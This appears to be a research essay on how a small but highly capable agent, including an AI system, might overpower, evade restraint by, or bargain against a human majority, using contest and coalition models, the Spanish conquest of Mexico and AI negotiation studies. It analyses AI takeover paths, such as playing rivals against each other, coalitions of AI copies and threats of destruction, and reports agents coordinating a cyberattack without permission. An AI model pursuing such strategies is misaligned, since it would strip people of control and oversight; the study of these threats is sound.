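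Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also disagree with Bostrom about whether it matters how capability grows. Bostrom imagines a project with a six-month lead. The project takes nine months to reach the point where the AI mostly drives its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the first point. In the simple race model, this acceleration makes no difference unless it changes one of the three times. Bostrom's view seems more plausible if a stronger attacker can break through a finished defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that how capability grows could matter once the outcome depends on relative capability.

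More rivals make victory harder. A leader with an independent 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals beats all ten only 35% of the time. Attacking more rivals may also take longer. Preparing 99 separate attacks one after another, at six days each, would take 594 days. But the rivals' numbers would protect them very little if all 99 ran the same software, because one flaw might then be enough to disable them all in six days.

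A leader that can win may still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of victory is above 60%, so the 35% chance against ten rivals would deter it. If a failed attack left it no worse off than peace, it would attack however small its chance of success. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. A system that turns out to be behind succeeds only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time, and it has no defence of its own while it prepares to attack.

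The model assumes that the systems cannot make deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a leader could accept concessions and then attack anyway, perhaps with a better chance of winning than before. If agents can make binding promises, they have less incentive to strike first.

### What wars and hacking tests can tell us

Nobody knows what m is for most real conflicts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions when they wrote their 2006 survey. The best-known evidence on wars between very unequal sides comes from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who compared those fought from 1800 to 1998. The stronger side won about 71% of them, but its success rate fell over time, and after 1950 the weaker side won about half.

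A 71% success rate would imply an m of about 0.4 if the stronger side had ten times the effective force in every war, and about 0.56 if it had five times. Either figure would put war among the contests that favour the poor. But these are not good estimates, because weak states that expect to be crushed often give in without a war, and the data exclude those cases. Strong states also tend to commit only part of their forces when the prize matters much more to their opponent, as in Hirshleifer's example of sides that value it at 400 and 100.

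Arreguín-Toft's own explanation was strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, such as army against army, the stronger side won about three quarters of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, such as when guerrillas avoided a large army seeking a decisive battle, the weaker side won more than 60% of the time. This suggests that choosing the right kind of conflict can make up for a large difference in resources. It doesn't show that the weaker sides were better planners in general, and most of them were trying to outlast an opponent rather than conquer it.

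Better fighting units can still lose to greater numbers. T. N. Dupuy studied combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War and found that equal forces had slightly unequal success. According to Hirshleifer, Dupuy attributed this to the greater effectiveness of German units. Germany nevertheless lost the war to a coalition with many more people and factories.

Some people expect AI to have little effect on the balance between attack and defence because past technologies have not clearly changed it. War deaths per person varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but had no obvious long-run trend. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. One possible reason is that every attacker also has to defend something, so a new weapon rarely helps only one side.

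Deaths are a poor measure of the balance, though. If attacking became much easier, wars might end quickly and kill fewer people, or states might be too frightened to start them. Cannons helped attackers by making castles much less useful, while machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War. An average over centuries can also hide changes in what one person can do. Modern guns and explosives let a single attacker kill many more people than a swordsman could, even if the balance between large states has stayed roughly the same.

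Tests of AI hacking in 2026 mostly measured the attacker's side. The UK AI Security Institute's price estimates for long hacking runs, for example, cover only the cost of trying to break in. Calculating an offence-defence balance also requires the cost of stopping the attempt, which a test without active defenders cannot provide. The same hacking skill could help security teams find flaws first, but they would still have to write fixes, test them and get people to install them.

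Giving defenders earlier access to new models is one way to make up for this. In the race model, a head start for defenders reduces the right-hand side of the condition by its length. Suppose attackers need 30 days to use a new model's hacking ability and defenders need 90 days to repair the flaws it finds. If both get the model on the same day, attackers have 60 days to strike. If defenders got it at least 60 days earlier than attackers, they would finish the repairs in time.

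AI companies began limiting early access to some of their strongest hacking models in 2026, partly to give defenders this kind of head start. If outsiders had to wait for an open-weight model with similar skill, the institute's measured lag of four to seven months would be long enough in the example. The head start would be shorter if someone stole the closed model or got similar help from another company. It would also do little for a hospital or small firm that takes a year to install updates.

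## When many weaker agents can restrain a stronger one

A majority that cannot copy a minority's strategy may still be able to forbid it, as Christiano points out in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines an agent that gathers resources by methods most people have scruples about. People who keep their scruples cannot copy it, so it pulls ahead unless the majority can agree to "crush anyone unscrupulous".

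Forbidding a strategy takes much less skill than copying it. A town can have locks, police and a court without being better at burglary than its burglars. In the 1% case, the other agents need only enough combined force to stop the able agent's strategy, even if they lack the ability to copy it.

The weaker agents would still have to notice the threat, agree on what to forbid, share the burden of enforcing it, and act before the stronger agent outgrows everyone willing to oppose it. Suppose the 1% agent has an ability of 10, so its effective force is 10 against the others' 99. If its force doubles every year relative to theirs, it overtakes them after about 3.3 years. If nobody notices until its force reaches 30, they have about 21 months left. If, in addition, agents with only 60 of the 99 units are willing to act, they have 12 months. If those agents also waste a third of their effort on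 quarrels and duplicated work, they have about five months.

Sharing the burden of enforcement is hard when the majority consists of many small agents. Under the crude formula, an ability of 10 raises the 1% agent's share of control to about 9.2%, which takes 8.2 percentage points from the others combined. Suppose they could prevent this by giving up the equivalent of 2 points. The group would benefit, but each of 99 equal agents stands to lose only 0.08 points, and enforcement by one agent alone would take twice what it owns. An equal split would take only 0.02 points from each, but every agent would rather the other 98 contributed.

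If three agents held 33% each instead, each would stand to lose about 2.7 points, so any one of them would gain by giving up the full 2 points alone. It would still prefer that one of the other two did so.

### Three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5

Even when a majority has enough force to restrain a stronger agent, its members may fear one another. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models this problem among agents who have no law to enforce their promises. A group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else, and the survivors then face the same choice among themselves. The final survivors divide the resources in proportion to their power, so each agent wants fewer partners, but survival matters most to all of them.

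Suppose there are three agents, with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them can eliminate the third, but then the stronger of the two eliminates the weaker:

- If 3 and 4 eliminate 5, then 4 eliminates 3.
- If 3 and 5 eliminate 4, then 5 eliminates 3.
- If 4 and 5 eliminate 3, then 5 eliminates 4.

The weaker member of each pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three agents stay. This doesn't require them to like one another or keep promises.

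The arrangement fails once one agent has more power than the other two together. If the strongest agent's power rises from 5 to 8, it can eliminate the other two without help, since they have only 7 between them. Greater ability has the same effect if effective power is resources times ability. To overpower the other two, the strongest agent would need to be just over 1.4 times as able as they are, while the weakest would need to be just over three times as able.

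The next case adds a fourth agent, the leader, which is much stronger than any of the other three. The outcome depends on how power is divided among those three as well as on their total power.

| Powers of the other three | Leader's power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 11 | The other three eliminate the leader and then stay together |
| 2, 3 and 7 | 11 | Nobody can safely eliminate anyone, so all four stay |
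| 3, 4 and 5 | 13 | The leader eliminates the other three |

In the first two rows, the three weaker agents have a total power of 12, enough to eliminate the leader. But in the second row, without the leader, the agent with 7 would be stronger than the agents with 2 and 3 together. Those two are safer with the leader there, so they leave it alone. They also refuse to join the leader against the agent with 7, because the leader would eliminate them next.

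The weaker agents can have little time to restrain the leader. If the leader in the first row grows 5% a year faster than the others, its power passes theirs in less than two years.

This model assumes that all agents know each other's power and that the stronger side always wins (extremely high decisiveness). If luck mattered more, the agent with 4 might gamble on joining the agent with 5. With a decisiveness of 1, it would have a 44% chance of winning the fight between them afterwards. The model also covers only permanent elimination, whereas a majority that forbids a strategy usually leaves the offender in place and has to keep enforcing the ban.

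### Keeping a coalition together

A stronger agent can try to break a ban by buying off some of its enforcers. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) examines when the prospect of later punishment can stop groups, as well as individuals, from breaking an arrangement.

In the first example, three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, decide every month which two of them will share a room. The table gives the value of each arrangement to each person.

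| Person | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they choose only once, no pair is stable. For instance, when Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both be better off sharing with each other.

If they choose every month, they can deter Bella from leaving. Suppose everyone expects that if Bella moves in with Carol this month, Ann and Carol will share from next month on and Bella will be alone. Bella then gets 3 for one month and 1 afterwards, instead of a steady 2. If δ is the weight she gives to next month compared with this one, she stays with Ann as long as

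(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 ≤ 2

which is true when δ is at least one half. The threat is credible because Carol likes sharing with Ann best, and Ann prefers Carol to being alone. If Ann later tried to leave Carol for Bella, Bella and Carol would share from the following month and Ann would be the one left out.

Only Bella has to fear punishment, because Carol cannot move in with her unless Bella agrees. Ali and Liu call the person singled out for punishment a scapegoat. They prove that if people are patient enough and no two of them have exactly the same interests, deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals. Competition authorities do something similar when they pardon the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess and fine the rest.

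Threatening to punish everyone works less well. Suppose two companies each get 2 if both hold back from a race and 0 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. They might agree to hold back, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. But once they are racing, both would gain by holding back again, so they have good reason to drop the punishment together. A company that expects this has little to fear from breaking the agreement. To be credible, a punishment has to hurt the offender and leave somebody else willing to carry it out.

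Secret payments can defeat this kind of enforcement. In another of Ali and Liu's examples, a buyer wants 10 units of a good, each worth $1 to it, and either of two suppliers can provide all 10 at no cost. In a single round, the buyer plays the suppliers off against each other and keeps the whole $10. The suppliers are the weaker agents here, but over repeated rounds they can limit the buyer to $4 and get $3 each.

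They do this by threatening to return to cut-throat competition if any of them makes a side deal that leaves the buyer with at least $4. Suppose everyone gives this round a weight of one third and all later rounds together two thirds. A supplier that takes such a deal gets at most $6 now and nothing later, a weighted average of $2 a round, so it refuses. A deal that leaves the buyer with less than $4 has no later consequences, but the buyer loses money on it.

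This works only if the other supplier can see who paid whom. If the payment is secret, the buyer can hand over the full $10 this round and keep everything in later rounds. The supplier then averages $3.33 instead of $3 and the buyer $6.67 instead of $4, so the arrangement collapses. Ali and Liu find a similar pattern when some agents can veto any decision. Repeated dealings can keep the veto holders from taking everything, but secret side payments undermine the more equal split.

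The model also assumes that everyone notices a breakaway and that a breach doesn't make the offender stronger. The second assumption is a serious limitation in the 1% case, where an agent might break a ban because doing so would make it too strong for the others to punish. Suppose Bella gives the future a weight of 0.9. If leaving Ann gives her more than about a 44% chance of keeping Carol permanently, she leaves despite the threat. Enforcement against a fast-growing agent therefore has to be quick as well as severe.

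### Differences in the ability to coordinate

More able agents may also be better at coordinating. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano worries that AI systems may have values that are easier to write down and reason about than human ones. These systems could then agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together. People who don't yet know what they want have to share control of whatever they produce together, which is harder. Unaligned AI systems with 1% of the resources might therefore form one very efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 others like it.

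Christiano expects people to manage reasonably well because they can pool their influence in several ways. They could divide what a coalition produces fairly and negotiate later about how to use it, vote to overrule certain uses, or rely on trusted parties. They could also hold a lottery. If 99 people with one unit of influence each let the winner control all 99 units, everyone's expected influence stays the same, but the winner can act as a single agent. He suggests delaying the draw so that people have time to become wiser and make bargains before they know who has won. These arrangements work better among people who have similar preferences, or who at least trust each other enough that nobody expects the winner to do something terrible.

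AI systems can also copy themselves. If the copies truly share one goal, nobody can break up their coalition by singling out one copy for punishment, because whatever harms that goal is equally bad for every copy. Ali and Liu show that a group with completely aligned interests can resist punishments that would split any other group.

The alignment has to be complete, though. In the model, even a tiny difference in interests will split a group if its members are patient enough. Copies of the same AI may well differ in this way, for instance if each cares about finishing its own task or making money for its own user.

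Commitments that others can check would help a breakaway coalition as well. Ali and Liu assume that its members can agree on what to do now but cannot commit to future actions. If Carol could commit to sharing with Bella every month, the threat to leave Bella on her own would be empty. AI systems might be able to make such commitments by letting one another inspect their code. The same technology could help the majority, since countries and companies that distrust each other could use it to check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

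METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had communicated without permission and worked together on a cyberattack. This shows that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers without a person organising them. It doesn't show that they shared long-term goals, that their cooperation would have survived an attempt to divide them, or that agents from rival companies would work together as easily.

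People have spent centuries building institutions that handle part of this problem in advance. A country with a police force has already agreed on many things to forbid, and it pays for enforcement through taxes, so citizens can't easily leave the cost to their neighbours. Courts also punish particular offenders instead of everyone. But these institutions are slow, especially when the threat is new and legislators must first define the offence. There is also no comparable police force between countries.

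### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. In August 1521, the army he led captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, and Spain then ruled the region for three centuries. At first, this looks like a small but able group overpowering a huge majority.

In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this and two other conquests to argue that an AI wouldn't need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He thinks better technology helped the Spaniards win but was far from overwhelming. Their guns took two minutes to reload, many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and they were nearly wiped out several times.

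Kokotajlo describes conquest as mostly a diplomatic process. The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight. Rivals may join without fighting if they expect the conqueror to win. Kokotajlo estimates that 98% of Cortés's army was native.

Suppose a group repeatedly fights opponents as strong as itself and absorbs half the strength of each one it beats. Its strength grows by 50% with every victory, so it needs 12 victories in a row to grow a hundredfold. If it has a 90% chance of winning each fight, it succeeds about 28% of the time. Groups that failed would leave much less of a mark on history, so it is risky to judge the chances of success from famous conquerors. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties of conquistadors had wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

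Historians put more weight on the people who did most of the fighting. Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that less than 1% of the attackers during the siege were Spaniards. Most were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves. Some came from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the empire, but most were the empire's own subjects.

These allies could leave, and tens of thousands of Nahuas went home after the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 in late June 1521, about a tenth of the Spanish force at the time. The Nahuas returned in July, when hunger, disease and house-to-house fighting had forced the defenders into one district of the city. After the surrender, about a thousand Spaniards were in a country they did not control, and the city-states of Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco seemed ready to take over the region.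 The wars continued for another 26 years.

The two accounts mostly agree about who was in the army, but they differ on whether the Spaniards were using their allies or the allies were using them. A reply to Kokotajlo cites another of Restall's works to argue that the native peoples were divided, often hostile to one another, and looked for allies against whichever local power was strongest. That was the Aztec Empire, so from Tlaxcala's perspective, in the siege many weaker agents successfully restrained a stronger one. But the native allies had no equally good plan for restraining the Spaniards afterwards.

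The native states had at least one good opportunity to stop the Spaniards. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan and killed or captured roughly 800 to 1,200 of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could probably have destroyed them but kept the alliance instead. The leaders had some reason to, since the empire surrounded Tlaxcala and the Spaniards looked like the smaller danger. The Tlaxcalteca also got better treatment than other native peoples under Spanish rule. But Spanish power grew as more ships arrived and the local population shrank, and the native states did not unite against the Spaniards in time.

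Disease makes it harder to say how much the conquest owed to skill. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed perhaps a fifth to a half of the capital's people. The historian Francis Brooks called the epidemic "a mild attack of smallpox", but McCaa (1995) disputes this in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*.

Kokotajlo has argued elsewhere that disease can't be the main explanation for European conquests, because the Portuguese seized much of the Indian Ocean's trade without that advantage. He also points out that the Spaniards would have been greatly outnumbered even if disease had killed nine tenths of the population. One critic answered that a society losing that many people may also lose its chain of command. This objection seems strong, because a majority that has lost its leaders may be unable to organise the many people it has left.

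The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that agents with a tiny share of the force can end up in charge if they join an existing conflict at the right moment. It is much weaker evidence that superior ability alone is enough, since the Spaniards also had horses, steel, immunity to smallpox and a home country that nobody there could attack. An AI system might find a similar opportunity by offering one company or country help against its rivals, each of which would have reason to accept a similar offer.

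### Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

AI companies and governments began to discuss limits on the pace of AI development in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate too. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed on its own to hosting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

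Embedded evaluators help with detection, which is probably the right place to begin because outsiders can't enforce a limit on a model they don't know about. Evaluators inside a company could notice a large internal lead, or a secret breach, much earlier than people who test released products, but only if the company lets them in and shows them everything relevant.

Agreement has gone less far. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed a model. Two weeks later, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super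 intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue. They could use these to negotiate a limit, but they haven't agreed on one.

Nobody has settled how to share the burden of restraint. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable for a company that expects its rivals to continue, but if every company reasons this way, only one with a clear lead will pause.

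OpenAI did bear some of the burden alone when it paused training. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, because its systems had caused the trouble. The pause is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would hold back to prevent a danger that falls mostly on other people.

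How closely other developers follow the American leaders limits what an agreement among those leaders could achieve. No Chinese developer signed the September accord, and the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only about four to seven months behind. If the leaders stopped for six months and the followers kept their pace, the followers would roughly catch up. They might slow somewhat without new American models to learn from, but a pause of a year or more would almost certainly need China's participation.

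These efforts are also a poor test of whether a majority can restrain a leader, because so far the leaders have mostly promised to restrain themselves. Governments are the outside agents that can force a company to stop, and some are preparing to use the law. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. At the national level, the accord provides for auditors but no legal penalty, so a company that quietly broke it would mainly risk its reputation.

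## Bargaining between agents of unequal ability

Forbidding a rival's strategy takes resources, and so does fighting the rival. If both sides can roughly predict how a struggle would end, they can agree to a similar division at once and keep the resources they would have used in the struggle.

Agents can also gain from bargaining because they want different things. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements with equal chances of controlling the first very capable AI system. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it, even if most habitats disappear. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 to it and otherwise gets nothing, so fighting is worth 50 on average. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists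 care about least. Each side might then get a guaranteed value of 60.

Tomasik thinks the terms of a deal to avoid a fight would roughly follow each side's chance of winning it, and cites the political scientist James Fearon for the same point about states. An agent with a 1% chance of winning would then get about 1%. But if fighting destroys something, both sides would also prefer many other deals to a fight. Suppose a fight would destroy a tenth of everything. The weaker agent could expect 0.9% from fighting and the other side 89.1%, so both gain from any deal that gives the weaker agent between 0.9% and 10.9%.

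### What each side gets if talks fail

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing one deal from a range of possible deals. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2007) describes the conditions he placed on it. The result should not depend on the units used to measure each side's utility. No other deal should be better for both sides, and two sides in identical positions should get the same. The most controversial condition is that removing options the two sides would not have chosen anyway should make no difference.

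The only rule that meets all four is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. If they are dividing a total of 1, and each values its share in proportion to its size, then

share = own disagreement payoff + ½ × (1 − both disagreement payoffs)

If the majority would get 0.99 of the total without a deal and the minority 0.01, nothing is left to divide and the split stays 99 to 1. If fighting is wasteful, the two sides divide the savings from avoiding it equally, which helps the minority much more relative to what it would get without a deal.

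| Share of the total that a fight destroys | Majority's disagreement payoff | Minority's disagreement payoff | Minority's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.009 | 5.9% |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.005 | 25.5% |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Ability affects the deal by changing the disagreement point, which is what each agent would expect to get from a fight. If the 1% agent has an ability of 10, the crude formula gives it about a 9% chance of winning. If a fight would destroy 10% of the total, this ability raises the agent's share of the deal from 5.9% to about 13%.

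A real majority might refuse to divide the savings equally, so these figures are not forecasts.

### Threats that the majority cannot copy

The minority can get the even split in the last row without a war if it can credibly threaten to leave both sides with nothing should they fail to agree. Christiano raises this problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, where a group with 1% of the resources threatens destruction to get a larger share.

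The majority could also threaten to destroy the world, but it would gain almost nothing from doing so. The minority risks its 1% share to get 50%, so its threat is worth making if the majority gives in more than 2% of the time. A majority that made the threat to get the last 1% would risk 99% and need the minority to give in more than 99% of the time. A counter-threat doesn't help the majority either, because disagreement is still worth nothing to both sides. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here, because the shares no longer add up to 1 if somebody destroys the world.

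The minority's threat is hard to make credible. If the majority refuses, the minority would lose the 1% it would otherwise keep by carrying out the threat, so it would rather back down. It could make the threat credible by committing in advance to carry it out. The threat could also be credible if the minority did not care much about being destroyed, which depends on its values rather than its ability.

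Under Nash's bargaining rule, the side more willing to risk getting nothing gets a larger share, even when both sides would lose everything if they failed to agree. Suppose the majority's utility is the square root of its share of the future, so it values the first quarter as much as the other three combined, while the minority values every part equally. The majority then gets only a third, because it has more to fear from ending up with nothing. Greater intelligence can also be a disadvantage, because threats only work on agents who can understand them.

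A bargainer's threat may work even if the bargainer is not certain to carry it out. *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* considers players who have only a small chance of being truly committed to their demands. Such a player can guarantee a share that is large relative to that chance by announcing a demand for a certain share plus compensation for any delay.

Giving in to a small group's threat of destruction could be disastrous for the majority if other small groups are watching. If the majority gave half of what it had left to each group that made the same threat, after three threats it would have 12.5% of what it started with. It therefore has good reason to refuse all such demands as a matter of policy, and even better reason to stop small groups from getting the means of destruction.

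Threats can also be gradual. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a union that can neglect a firm's machines during wage talks, while management can switch to technology that suits the workers less. Each can hurt the other without hurting itself. In their model, the two parties take turns making offers, and the party making an offer can also delete a small part of the possible outcomes. Each deletes the outcomes the other likes best.

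When the parties divide a total of 1 and get nothing without a deal, this model implies that each party's share is proportional to how much it can destroy per turn. A party with a third of its rival's destructive power gets a quarter of the total, however much it owns. The parties settle immediately, so neither destroys anything. Dasgupta and Maskin expect some destruction if the parties are unsure how much damage the other can do, and suggest that strikes are partly a way to find out.

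### Taking turns to make offers

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied bargaining in which disagreement hurts the players only by delaying a deal. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a cake until one accepts. Each player's discount factor, δ, applies to the wait between one offer and the next.

The player making an offer gives the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If player 1 keeps x when it proposes, and player 2 keeps y when it proposes, then

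1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

Solving these gives player 1's share when it moves first:

x = (1 − δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If player 1's discount factor is 0.99 and player 2's is 0.9, player 1 gets 0.1/0.109, or about 92%. If player 2 moves first instead, player 1 still gets about 91%, so patience matters much more than making the first offer.

Patient agents do better in bargaining because they can reject a bad offer and wait for a better one, whereas in the models of saving they got richer by consuming less. Their ability to wait might have little to do with their values. For example, a company that will run out of money in March is an impatient bargainer even if its owners care a great deal about the next century.

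Rubinstein's formula doesn't include the players' starting resources, but it applies only to what they need each other's agreement to get. Suppose the majority has 99 units, the minority has 1, and they are bargaining over a joint project worth another 10. A patient minority that gets 92% of the project ends up with about 10.2 of the 110 units, or 9%.

Some bargainers have options besides waiting. Powell (1996) gives the examples of a party that can force a dispute into binding arbitration, a coalition partner that can bring down a government, and interest groups in 23 American states that can put a question to voters. If the impatient player could get 30% from a court, the patient one would have to offer about that much instead of 8%.

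### When one side is getting stronger

A deal can fail even when both sides have full information and would prefer it to fighting. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, explained how this happens when power is shifting. The side gaining power cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms later, so the declining side may fight before it weakens further.

Suppose the majority has a 90% chance of beating the able agent today but only a 10% chance a year from now. A fight destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner keeps the rest forever. This year accounts for only 1% of the total value at stake, because the future is long.

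If the majority fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72% of the total, and the agent can expect 8%. Both would prefer a peaceful split that gives the majority 80% and the agent 20%. But in a year, fighting would give the agent an expected 72% of the remaining value, so it would no longer accept 20%. Even if the agent gave up all of this year's value, the majority could not count on more than about 29% of the total by waiting. The majority therefore fights now, although this wastes a fifth of the future.

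In this example, the majority would wait if fighting destroyed more than about 44% of the total. It would also wait if the shift were small. If the agent's chance of winning rose only from 10% to 15%, the majority could still get up to 88% by waiting. The danger therefore comes from rapid growth in ability, and a long future makes it worse because nothing the agent can hand over today would compensate the majority for losing everything later.

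The rising agent may have its own reason to delay a deal. Tomasik thinks a compromise should account for each side's potential for growth, and he would not want the small movement against wild-animal suffering to settle early for too little. He compares this to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and two years later its market value was below that.

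### Whether AI systems could make binding promises

If the rising agent could guarantee the majority 80% forever, the problem in the example would disappear. AI systems might be able to give such a guarantee by letting others inspect their code, as they might within a coalition.

However, the majority would need to know that the code it inspected is the code running, and that the agent cannot rewrite itself to remove the promise or build a successor that lacks it. The promise would also have to cover technologies not yet invented. This is especially hard if the agent is much more capable than its inspectors, because it may see loopholes that they miss.

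Tomasik doubts that learning systems can reliably preserve their goals for billions of years. He also points out that whoever controls a distant galaxy could destroy inspectors sent there, and nobody could easily verify what had happened. He suggests dividing up space before anyone sets out, or giving every region a proportionate mix of factions that can keep one another in check. The second idea relies less on promises because each faction keeps some power everywhere.

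A greater ability to make binding commitments can also make bargaining more dangerous. If two AI systems each commit to demanding at least 60% of what they are dividing before learning what the other has done, they can't reach a deal. To avoid this, they would need to agree beforehand on how to resolve clashing demands, such as by lottery.

Verifiable commitments could probably remove much of the problem between AI systems of similar ability. Such commitments would be less useful to people facing an AI system they don't understand. Those people might be safer if they kept control of the system's chips or slowed its growth, which would reduce the shift in power itself.

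### What the other side doesn't know

Private information is a separate advantage from recklessness or negotiating skill. Suppose the majority doesn't know whether the agent would have a 40% or a 10% chance of winning a fight, and a fight would destroy 20 of the 100 units at stake. A strong agent can expect 32 units from fighting and a weak one 8. The majority has to choose between two offers:

- If it offers 32, both types accept and it keeps 68.
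- If it offers 8, a weak agent accepts and the majority keeps 92. A strong agent fights and the majority can expect 48.

If the majority thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is strong, the low offer is worth 78.8 on average, and the majority risks making it. They then fight 30% of the time, although both sides would have preferred a deal. If the majority thinks the chance is above about 55%, it makes the high offer, and a weak agent gains 24 units by not revealing its weakness.

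A strong agent wants to prove its strength but may have to reveal secret methods to do so. An agent that is good at prediction might also work out what others are hiding, which would give it an informational advantage.

### AI agents that negotiate for people

Researchers have begun to measure negotiating skill by having stronger and weaker AI models bargain with each other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 products from a set of 100 vehicles, electronic devices and properties. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost, the buyer had one of five budgets, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree.

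Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of using a weaker model by comparing 39 cases in which every pairing they examined reached a deal. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. The average sale was worth $1.4 million, so the percentages probably reflect mostly expensive property.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee told the AI model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and got a budget of $100. The agents then made deals without further instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In one of the others, everyone had Opus and the agents made 186 deals, which the employees then carried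 out.

| Experiment | When the weaker model buys | When the weaker model sells |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Pays 1.1% to 2.1% more | Receives 6.9% to 14.1% less |
| Anthropic | Pays $2.45 more, or 12% of the mean price | Receives $2.68 less, or 13% of the mean price |

Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic warns that it may have overstated the effect on prices if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues for small sums, so they had little reason to exploit one another.

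People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A group that is losing out to better negotiators may therefore be slow to realise it. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so people with a weaker model couldn't make up the difference that way.

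In the simulated sales, some of the worst results came from giving away information. Buyers sometimes revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above the normal retail price. Weaker models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget nearly 12% of the time, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's o3. o3 was the best at holding out for a good price but completed fewer deals than average, and a seller who holds out can lose more from missed sales than it gains from better prices.

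Getting a good deal also depends on finding the right partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. It tested whole markets and did not match strong negotiators against weak ones. When customers' agents received 100 search results instead of three, the customers ended up worse off by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than a better offer. An agent could therefore get ahead in such a market by replying faster, even if it was no better at bargaining.

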